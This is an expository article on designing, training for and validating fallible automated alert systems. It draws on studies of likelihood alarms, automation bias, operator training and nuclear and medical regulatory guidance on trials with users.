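Designers can make doubtful alerts look different from probable ones instead of hiding them. A likelihood alarm system does this with a second threshold. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested one in a simulated chemical plant, where a scripted aid checked containers of finished product.

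Out of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. In the two-level version, the aid showed red for a suspected fault and green otherwise. Its threshold was low, so it showed red for 29 of the faulty containers and 39 good ones. The three-level version kept this threshold and added a higher one, which split the 68 alerts into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms.

| | Containers | Faulty | Good | Share faulty |
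|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two levels** | | | | |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| Red | 68 | 29 | 39 | 43% |
| **Three levels** | | | | |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| Amber | 52 | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |

The three-level aid gives the operator more information about each alert, but it gives alerts for the same containers and is no better at detecting faults.

Sixty people used either a two-level or a three-level alert aid while also calculating orders for chemicals. Among the half who had no way to check the alerts, those with the two-level aid ordered a repair for about 70% of its red alerts. Those with the three-level aid responded to 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the amber warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions.

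Half of the participants could click to see data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Those with the two-level aid checked 92% of its alerts. Those with the three-level aid also checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and mostly accepted the rest. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions. With or without the option to check, people with the three-level aid completed more orders correctly and trusted their aid more.

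When people did not check the alerts, they made better decisions with three levels than with two because they made fewer needless repairs. If they chose at random among alerts of the same colour, they would have left about 9 of the 29 detected faults unrepaired with two levels and about 10 or 11 with three. More than half of the true alerts in the three-level system were amber, and people ignored most of those. Wiczorek and Manzey describe this as the cry-wolf effect moving from the alarms to the warnings.

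In a second experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students a similar task and added a four-level version. This split the warnings into 18 amber ones, half of them true, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of them true. The last two rows of the table are estimates that again assume random choices within each colour.

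| | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarms answered | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber warnings answered | – | – | 12 of 18 |
| Yellow warnings answered | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 21.8 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Detected faults left unrepaired (estimate) | 12.8 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added level. Both graded versions significantly reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced missed faults. The team also considered whether students using the four-level version had simply treated yellow like green, in which case a two-level alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

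The scoring also affects how far these results apply to a plant. Participants lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so it made sense to ignore any alert that was probably false. If a miss could destroy the tank, the operator should check the amber warnings too, but people are less likely to do so once they have learned to treat amber as "probably nothing".

In the 2015 experiment reported in *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, undergraduates ran a simplified simulation of a plant with two-state or three-state alarms. They performed better with three-state alarms and trusted them more.

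Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley found no such benefit in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), where people judged whether an image of random dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer either alone or with an estimate of how strong the evidence was. People performed about equally well with both versions, but far worse than they could have with the best use of the aid. In their 2019 paper, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in another experiment in words, with or without a graphic. Performance was again similar across formats.

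The amount of other evidence may explain some of the difference. When people in the container task couldn't check, they had only the colour and just had to decide which colours to answer. In the dot task, people also saw the image and had to combine their own impression with the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley compared their results with several models of how people might do this. In one inefficient model, the person settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of about 2.95, always obeying the aid gives about 2.95 and combining the two perfectly gives about 3.1, but tossing a coin gives only about 1.8. A more detailed cue can't help much if people combine it this badly with what they see.

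The aids also differed in reliability. Under the scoring in the container task, an alert was worth answering if it was more than 50% likely to be true. With the two-level alarm, 43% of alerts were true. Grading separated them into alerts that were 88% likely to be true, which were worth answering, and alerts that were 29% likely to be true, which were not. When an aid is right 93% of the time, a grade should change the decision in far fewer cases. The confidence labels of 90% and 60% on advice about uninhabited vehicles had the same weakness, because accepting the advice was the better choice at both levels. Designers should therefore work out the share of alerts that are true (the PPV) at each level before testing a graded alarm. If the operator should respond the same way at every level, the grades are unlikely to help.

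Having a second task may also matter, because graded alerts can help a busy operator decide which ones are worth an interruption. But this can't be the whole explanation. In a dissertation on a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm a lower alert threshold did to people's other tasks.

An alert's urgency is different from its likelihood of being correct. Song and Wolfe describe a driving-simulator study in which graded alerts reduced inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings, and drivers trusted them more than single-stage alerts. Real vehicle systems may grade warnings by urgency. An alert for a nitrogen failure that is 20% likely and would leave six minutes to act is urgent but probably false, so a single colour scale can't show the operator both facts.

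### Showing the evidence

A display can also help the operator judge an alert by showing what the system found. The alert's sound can carry some of this information too. Patient monitors may use the same general alarm for breathing, oxygen and heart problems, so a clinician who hears it twice has to work out whether one problem has repeated or a second has begun. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* found that auditory icons, sounds that suggest the problem they stand for, worked better than tones. Icons would presumably also mislead clinicians more than tones if the system identified the wrong problem.

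It is hard to decide how much to show the operators of a complicated plant. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a screen designed for an AI system that diagnoses abnormal conditions. Cho and Lee worked out what operators need to know at each step between noticing a problem and choosing a procedure.

| What the operator needs to know | What the screen shows |
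|---|---|
| What is probably wrong? | The top diagnosis and its procedure, with other candidates and their confidence levels on request |
| How much time is left? | The time until the reactor shuts down automatically, coloured by risk |
| Where is the cause? | A plant diagram, with systems coloured by how much they contributed to the diagnosis |
| Does the evidence fit? | Whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the procedure, and any instruments that seem faulty |

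The operator can select any item to see the readings behind it and their trends. She doesn't have to change screens, which should make it quicker to check the diagnosis against the evidence. The list of conditions is especially useful because she can compare it with the procedure without understanding the AI model.

Two features could still lead to errors. Cho and Lee want operators to compare several possible diagnoses, but the screen shows only the top one until the operator selects it. An operator in a hurry may never see the second. The screen also lists instruments only when its check finds a fault. If the check misses a stuck transmitter, operators may take the empty space as confirmation that every instrument is working, and the false reading may also satisfy the conditions for the wrong procedure. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the design with operators. They plan to connect it to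 a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

Operators could also choose how much evidence they see. People may read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this with an aid that was right on 80% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with a plain display, 50 with a fuller one, and 50 in which they chose between the two before each mission.

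Students given the choice opened the fuller display on 41% of missions, but having the choice did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did. In this experiment, the fuller display made decisions faster but did not improve accuracy. It did improve accuracy overall when the team combined this experiment with its earlier ones, so the lack of improvement here may partly reflect chance.

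Operators who choose when to look at the evidence need to know when they might be wrong. A student who feels sure of a bad decision has no reason to open the fuller display. Fatigue could make this worse, since the naval personnel who stayed awake all night became more confident in their false detections. A safer design might open the evidence automatically when the diagnosis conflicts with a reading, and otherwise let the operator decide whether to open it.

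### Recommending or only informing

Some researchers would remove the recommendation altogether. An operator who sees only "nitrogen flow low, valve set to open" has to work out what to do instead of accepting a plan. This could reduce automation bias, but it also takes more thought when time is short.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an online study of 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six health systems. Under a time limit, each clinician decided whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They received either no AI help, a simulated AI's summary of the patient's information, or the summary followed by a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong.

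Clinicians were more likely to be right with the summary and recommendation than with no help. The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant either. The study therefore supports giving clinicians a summary and a recommendation instead of nothing, but it can't show that the recommendation itself helped. Neither kind of help slowed decisions.

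The clinicians disagreed sharply about the recommendations. Some liked being able to check their own decision against them, while others thought the advice lacked nuance and could bias them. The recommendations appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made an initial decision. In a real emergency, information arrives gradually, so the system has to either give advice early, with incomplete evidence, or wait and risk giving it too late.

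In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated recommendations from information more fully. They had 142 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles on 120 missions, half with recommendations and half without. One group saw no extra information. Another saw the system's final score for each vehicle's speed, fuel use and visibility, and a third also saw how the system had calculated those scores. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

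| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all groups | 89% | 85% |
| Correct choices, groups with extra information | 91% | 86% |
| Time for a correct decision, all groups | 16.1 s | 17.4 s |
| Correctly judged whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Removing the recommendations made students only about one percentage point better at judging the information, and their choices were less accurate. The students had to report after every mission whether the information was accurate, which probably made them check it more than operators normally would, with or without a recommendation.

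Extra information significantly improved students' accuracy only when they also had recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information needs a recommendation to be useful, but its effect did not differ significantly with and without recommendations. The result is still evidence against the hope that people will use information better without advice.

The fullest display was also easier to use than the intermediate one. Students who could see how the system had calculated its scores made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw only the final scores, and they reported a lower workload. The display showed the calculations as simple symbols beside each bar, so students didn't have to reconstruct them. Extra detail can save time if it replaces work operators would otherwise do in their heads.

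Designers can also change when a recommendation appears. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments in which people had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice. They accepted less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and found the system less useful. In another experiment, conducted under time pressure, people responded faster when they saw the advice first, with similar accuracy. Delaying the advice may therefore suit a slow diagnosis better than a tank emergency in which operators have six minutes left to act.

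The system could also recommend a check before it recommends an action. For the tank, it could show "compare nitrogen flow with the valve position" instead of "switch to backup nitrogen", since at a PPV of 9% the operator should usually check first. The check has to use a different instrument from the one that raised the alert. Neither Mastrianni and colleagues nor Gegoff and colleagues tested this kind of recommendation. A simulator trial could compare it with a direct instruction by seeding false alerts and counting how many of those alerts operators act on in each condition.

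## Training operators to work with fallible alerts

Operators have to learn how far to rely on an alert system, even when its display is good. A trainer can tell them how often the system is wrong, let them experience some of its errors, give them feedback on their own decisions, or have them practise a routine for checking alerts. These methods are meant to change different things, so tests have to measure different results for each one.

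| Training | What it is meant to change | What a test should show if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Telling operators the error rates | Trust and response bias (c) | Operators act on more or fewer alerts, depending on the PPV and the cost of each error |
| Letting them experience errors | Trust, and willingness to check | More checks before acting, and fewer wrong diagnoses accepted |
| Feedback on decisions | The weight they give the system compared with their own judgement | Higher discrimination (d′) with the system than without it, even after the feedback stops |
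| Practising a checking routine | Discrimination | Fewer false alerts acted on, and just as many true ones |

Suppose operators act on 90% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, and training cuts the 40% to 25%. If they still act on 90% of true alerts, their d′, which measures how well they distinguish true alerts from false ones, has risen from about 1.5 to 2.0. If they now act on only 80% of true alerts, their d′ is still about 1.5, and they have become more reluctant to act. A trainer who counts only the false alerts that operators act on would see the same improvement in both cases.

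### Telling operators how often the system is wrong

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people, mostly students, look for mines in sonar images of the sea floor. Half of the images contained an artificial mine. A simulated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. Everyone used the aid at two settings, which differed in response bias (how readily it classed something as a mine) but not in how well it distinguished mines from other objects. Before each block with the aid, the researchers told half of the participants whether its false-alarm rate was high or low.

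| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, per 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses, per 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| Images the aid classified correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Images participants classified correctly | 81% | 82% |
| Response bias of participants who knew the rate | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Response bias of participants who did not | 1.12 | 1.01 |

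Participants who did not know the rate reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so, while the informed group's reporting hardly changed. The informed group also trusted the aid more. Trust did not differ between the two settings, although the paper concludes that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed participants.

Knowing the rate did not improve anyone's discrimination. Participants classified 84% of the images correctly in their second block without the aid, so the aid had given them no visible benefit. Their d′ was significantly lower with the high false-alarm setting than in that unaided block.

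Knocton and colleagues consider the informed group's steadier bias an advantage because the number of mines had not changed, but this is debatable. A bias of about 1 is a strong tendency to answer "no mine". With mines in half the images, the best value would be about 0 if misses and false alarms were equally bad, and lower if misses were worse. The uninformed group's shift was therefore, if anything, in the right direction.

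The instructions may also have confused people. They gave the false-alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials", but these were shares of the images without mines. Over all the images, the rates were 12% and 6%. The script as printed also seems to pair the high setting with fewer detected mines, although the aid detected more at that setting.

Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people the PPV instead. This would suit the tank operator better too, because the PPV is the probability that the chime she hears signals a real problem.

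### Feedback on decisions

A common view is that people follow a system when they trust it more than themselves. If so, feedback could help by correcting either their trust or their self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who sorted good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. They then worked with a simulated aid that was either better or worse than they were. Everyone practised with feedback, but during the test only half were still told after each decision whether they had been right.

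| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Weaker aid, feedback | Weaker aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's own d′ | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Students' d′ with the aid | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

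Feedback made students follow the better aid more, and their accuracy improved. Without feedback, they did not do significantly better with this aid than they had alone. With the weaker aid, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback did not help. Feedback increased compliance and reliance overall, with no significant difference between the two aids, although students should have learned to ignore the weaker one.

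The results fit the theory poorly. Feedback raised confidence instead of lowering it, and did not significantly change trust, although the abstract reports an increase. Students trusted the weaker aid less than their own judgement but still followed it to some extent. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they ought to take some of its advice, even if it is poor, and to contribute something themselves, however good the aid is.

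All the students had 80 practice trials with the aid and feedback. Those who then stopped getting feedback did no better with the good aid than without it. This matters in a control room, where an operator who silences an alert may never find out whether it was true. A trainer could partly make up for the missing feedback by replaying last month's alerts and showing operators what engineers later found.

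### Letting operators experience the aid's errors

The best evidence on exposure to errors comes from a series of experiments in Berlin with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurs, an aid raises an alarm, names the probable cause and recommends or carries out the repair. Participants can verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays visible only ten seconds, so the log records exactly what they checked.

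In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used this system. During training, some saw it give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of them.

The effect on catching a wrong diagnosis is much less certain. Five of the 24 participants accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, and they tended to check less. With 12 people in each group, even a split of four errors to one could easily be due to chance.

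*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) followed this up with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis after training was wrong. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

| | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
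| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

A single early failure cut acceptance of the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%, a statistically significant difference. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. The difference in checking seems too small to explain all of the drop in errors, so the early failure may also have made students pay more attention to what they read.

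*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The later result is consistent with this, because two students still accepted the wrong diagnosis, but it suggests that experience can make such errors much rarer.

### Checking without taking in the answer

A checking routine lists the readings an operator should compare before acting, such as the nitrogen flow and the valve position. Participants in the Berlin experiments were taught to cross-check the aid. The experiments show how a routine can fail, but none compared people who had practised one with people who had not.

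Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of those five could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.

An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Of 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had checked everything they needed to. They spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on readings that agreed with the aid, whereas people who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing.

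In a log of opened displays, all these people would have appeared to make a complete check. A better routine might have the operator say what she expects before she looks, such as "if the valve has failed, the flow should be close to zero", and then read out the actual value. An experimenter could test this routine against an ordinary checklist by counting how many false alerts operators catch with each.

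Effort also affects whether people keep to a routine. In the earlier experiment, participants checked almost all the necessary readings when the fault was simple. The hardest faults required them to change a control and watch the effect. Participants whose aid would carry out the repair for them often skipped that step.

### Whether experience of one error helps with another

An aid that raises alerts and explains them can fail at either task. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people who have seen an aid miss faults are also more careful about wrong diagnoses. They warned all participants that the aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the participants and none for the rest. In the test that followed, it missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis. The analysis included 23 people.

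| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning did little by itself. Eight in ten people who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid missed. After experiencing that one miss, they did almost as well as the other group. But neither the training nor the misses during the test protected people from the aid's wrong diagnosis. On average, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's earlier, correct diagnoses.

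Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the plant more closely when the aid gave no alert. A training programme should therefore include every important kind of failure. For the tank, this means at least a missed nitrogen failure, a false alert from a stuck transmitter, and a true alert that attributes a valve fault to the pump.

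This narrow effect does not necessarily conflict with the finding that false alarms can lower reliance as well as compliance, because the tasks differ. Missed faults and wrong diagnoses involve two visibly separate functions of the life-support aid, while an alert and its absence come from the same detector.

### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the experimenters put errors into three of the six recommendations.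 According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians' reasoning scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice, even though they could choose not to consult it.

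The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it, according to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. The course prevented a good deal of harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but achieved nothing if they would also have lost 14. To find out, researchers would have to give correct and incorrect advice to both trained and untrained physicians, then compare the losses.

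Part of the 14-point gap may also come from the lack of correct advice on three cases. The comparison group had correct advice on all six, so the other group would have scored lower than the comparison group even if it had received no advice on those three. A group without AI would show how much of the gap came from being misled.

Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a reminder at the moment of decision, with a start date of January 2026. Physicians see ChatGPT's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The baseline accuracy tells them the error rate, and the confidence signal could help them tell right advice from wrong if low confidence reliably marks wrong advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for medical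 students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice using a chatbot, and notes that little research has evaluated automation bias at this stage of training.

### How long the effects last

In the 2012 experiment, the early failure made students trust the aid less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they kept checking the aid's diagnoses almost completely for the whole two-hour session. A trainer who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the early failure no longer affected them. The two students who accepted the wrong diagnosis despite an earlier failure had both seen 20 correct ones in between. The effect of the failure may have been starting to fade, or this may be chance.

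Two hours is far too short to show how often operators need retraining. The tank detector gives about ten true alerts in fourteen months, so an operator would need more than two years to see 20 correct diagnoses. In that time, the operator could forget the lesson regardless of how the aid performed.

To measure retention, a plant could test some operators one month after training and others after six months. It should not rely on testing the same people twice, because operators learn from their errors in the first test. In Berlin, people who had only been warned learned this way from the first fault they missed.

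### After a model update

What operators learn about a detector's false alarms can stop being true when the model is updated. Suppose the tank detector often gives false alarms when a pump starts, and the operator has learned to dismiss any alert at that moment. Engineers then retrain the model and the false alarms stop. If she keeps dismissing those alerts, most of the ones she ignores will now be true. The crew may respond to nitrogen failures no better than before, even though the detector has improved, and she won't discover the change unless she starts checking those alerts again.

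The mine-detection experiment is of limited use here because its aid also changed settings, and half of the participants did not know the new rate. Their response bias shifted only slightly, and they had not built up habits over months of work.

Before an update, engineers can run the old and new models on the same stored cases and list where their outputs differ. Trainers can then tell operators how the PPV has changed and turn the most important differences into short simulator scenarios. These should include alerts that operators used to be right to ignore. If only the threshold has changed, a briefing on the new PPV may be enough. But if the model now makes different kinds of error, operators probably need to experience them, since a general warning helped the people in Berlin so little.

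### Alerts that operators cannot check in time

Training can help an operator tell true alerts from false ones only if she has some evidence that separates them. Suppose the nitrogen check takes 40 seconds, but she has only 20 seconds to act. If she acts on all 110 of the detector's alerts, she makes 100 needless switches to the backup supply. If she ignores them all, she misses 10 failures. If she acts on a random half, she makes about 50 needless switches and misses about 5 failures.

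Telling her the PPV can help her choose the least harmful of these policies. Experience of false alarms may make her more reluctant to act, and feedback may make her more consistent, but neither helps her tell which 10 alerts are true. A checking routine won't help either if she has no time to finish it. For her to do better, engineers would have to alert her earlier or put an independent flow reading beside the alert so that she can compare the two at a glance.

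## Deciding whether a system is ready for live operation

If operators have no time to check an alert, and no redesign can give them that time, the company may have to keep the system out of the control room. Managers can make that decision more honestly if they have agreed beforehand on what the system must achieve. By the planned launch date, the company has already spent the money, and managers may be tempted to treat a crew that accepted a false diagnosis as an exception.

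### From stored data to full use

Companies usually introduce an alert system in stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model test on stored data | How well the model separates known faults from normal running | How people respond, or how the model handles faults missing from the data |
| Simulator trial | Whether crews accept wrong advice, ignore true alerts or run out of time | How often alerts will sound in the real plant |
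| Redesign and retest | Whether a change solved the problem without causing another | Anything else a simulator leaves out |
| Shadow mode | The false-alarm rate on live data | How people respond |
| Limited live use | How operators behave once the system is no longer new | How they would handle a rare emergency |
| Full use | Effects across all shifts and sites | What would have happened without the system |

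The order of shadow-mode runs and simulator trials is flexible. A short shadow-mode run can come first and supply realistic errors to insert into the simulator trial, and a longer run can follow the redesign.

Retesting can leave a plant with too few crews for the final validation. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), usually known as NUREG-0711, describes how staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review control-room designs. Under this guidance, a company should generally test a correction with the method that revealed the problem. It should also exclude anyone who took part in earlier evaluations from the final validation. If a plant with five shift crews uses two in an early trial and the other three in a retest, it has none left for the final validation unless it can borrow crews from a similar plant.

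In shadow mode, the system runs on live data but the crew doesn't receive its alerts. Engineers can count false alarms caused by noisy transmitters and maintenance work, which may be missing from the stored data. They learn much less about missed failures. In a month of shadow mode, the tank detector will produce about seven false alarms, but there is roughly an even chance that no nitrogen failure will occur.

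The Boston-area hospitals that ran Epic's sepsis model in shadow mode had enough cases to measure both false alarms and missed sepsis. By Tuttle and colleagues' figures, the model would have flagged about 4,500 of nearly 32,000 hospital stays, including roughly 3,800 without sepsis, and missed about 400 stays with sepsis. Before any nurse hears an alert, a hospital can use such figures to estimate the extra work the alerts would create, but not to predict whether nurses would still be answering them after a month.

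Managers also have to decide in advance what to do if an alert hidden from the crew looks real. Keeping quiet about a suspected nitrogen failure would be indefensible, but if engineers phone the control room about every alert, the crew is no longer working without the system. One compromise is for engineers to pass on an alert only when the plant readings support it, and to record each time they do.

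A plant can also install new displays beside the old ones before the new ones work, so that operators get used to them. The NRC warns that operators may try to use such a display without realising that it doesn't work yet, so the plant should mark it clearly.

In limited live use, operators act on the new alerts at one console or site while the old alarms stay on as a backup. Managers can see whether people keep checking the alerts, and can switch the system off if they don't. But with both systems running, operators may hear two alarms for one fault or see two values for the same reading, and they may disagree about which display to use.

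Introducing a system at different sites at different times also lets researchers compare sites that have it with sites that don't yet. Kaiser Permanente, a US health care provider, did this with a statistical model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar and colleagues report that 19 hospitals introduced the system between August 2016 and February 2019. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts before contacting hospital staff.

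The patient's score crossed the alert threshold in 15,487 hospital stays where the system was active and in 28,462 where it was not. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system. The study did not assign hospitals at random, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. The result also reflects the whole programme, including the remote nurses, so a hospital that installed only the model might not see the same benefit.

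### Writing the pass criteria in advance

Suppose a company wants to add AI alerts with recommended actions to the methanol console. If the nitrogen supply fails, the tank reaches its safety limit in six minutes. The company plans three months in shadow mode and a simulator trial with 24 crews, each of which will receive wrong advice once in each of four scenarios. Few plants have 24 crews, so some would have to come from other sites. Before starting, the company could set these criteria:

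| Measure | Limit | Where the company measures it |
|---|---|---|
| New alerts at the console | No more than two an hour, averaged over any shift | Shadow mode |
| Share of alerts that are true (PPV) | At least 30% | Shadow mode |
| Wrong advice accepted | No more than 4 of 96 cases overall, and no more than 2 of 24 in any scenario | Simulator |
| Response time in the worst scenario | Every crew switches to backup nitrogen within four minutes | Simulator |

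The company also needs a rule for when to stop. It could end the trial and redesign the system as soon as two crews lose the tank after following the system's advice. In live use, it could switch the system off after one near miss of this kind.

If the 96 decisions were independent, four or fewer acceptances would give 95% confidence that crews accept less than 10% of wrong advice. Decisions by the same crew are usually related, so the real confidence is somewhat lower. The limit is also strict, because a system whose crews would accept 5% of wrong advice in the long run would have slightly less than an even chance of passing. The company can test more crews or accept some unnecessary redesigns, but it should not relax the limit after seeing the results.

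The NRC uses pass/fail measures to decide whether a design is acceptable, and diagnostic measures to help explain why crews struggled. A pass limit can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of one or more existing systems, or expert judgement. The four-minute limit comes from the time the tank takes to reach its safety limit. The limit on wrong advice is a judgement, so the company should record its reasons for choosing it. The NRC also expects a margin for error, because performance may vary more in the plant than in the trial.

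### When the average improves but one scenario gets worse

The limit for each scenario matters because an average can hide a serious problem. In these invented results, the figures are the share of crews who respond correctly:

| Scenario | Present alarms | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply fails on a quiet shift | 80% | 95% |
| Nitrogen supply fails during an alarm flood | 70% | 85% |
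| A stuck transmitter causes a false alert | 75% | 95% |
| Nitrogen supply fails, but the new system blames the pump | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 76% | 81% |

The average success rate rises by five percentage points, but in the last scenario the share of crews who fail rises from 20% to 50%. Weighting the scenarios by how often they occur can make this increase in failures even harder to notice. If the last scenario accounts for one fault in ten and the others for three in ten each, the average rises from 75.5% to 87.5%.

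With those weights, for every 100 faults, the new system prevents 15 failures in the first three scenarios and adds three in the last. It therefore does more harm than good if a failure in the last scenario is more than five times as bad as one in the first three. That is possible, because a crew that has slowed the pump may think it has dealt with the fault and stop looking.

The NRC expects companies to set pass/fail measures for each scenario, so passing three scenarios would not make up for failing the fourth. The company would have to correct the pump diagnosis, or at least show the evidence against it, and then retest that scenario.

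### What authorities require

US nuclear and medical guidance, European aviation guidance and the EU's AI Act all deal with the people who use a system, but require different amounts of evidence. The table compares their positions as of October 2026. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Document | Status | Trials with users |
|---|---|---|
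| NRC, NUREG-0711 | Current guidance for NRC reviewers | Yes, except for minor changes |
| EASA, AI concept paper | Guidance from 2024, with a new issue and formal specifications still at the proposal stage | An established source of evidence for flight decks, but no general human-factors rule for air traffic control equipment |
| FDA, human-factors guidance | Non-binding guidance from 2016 | Yes, for tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm |
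| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but high-risk duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specifically, but people must be able to oversee the system |

NUREG-0711 describes the most demanding trial, integrated system validation, in which a company tests its equipment, software, procedures and staff together in a realistic simulator. The participants should be licensed operators or other staff who will actually use the system, not trainers or engineers, and the company can't choose only its best crews. The team running the trial can't include anyone who helped design the system. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted.

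The 2012 edition is still the NRC's reference, and the agency's updated guidelines on control-room interfaces (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) point to it for review procedures. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains that the 2012 criteria were meant for large light-water reactors, the usual type in US plants. The new guidance lets reviewers adapt their work to other designs, some of which may need few operators or none on site. These documents apply to control rooms with or without AI. Bye thinks validation requirements should stay the same whatever technology the system uses.

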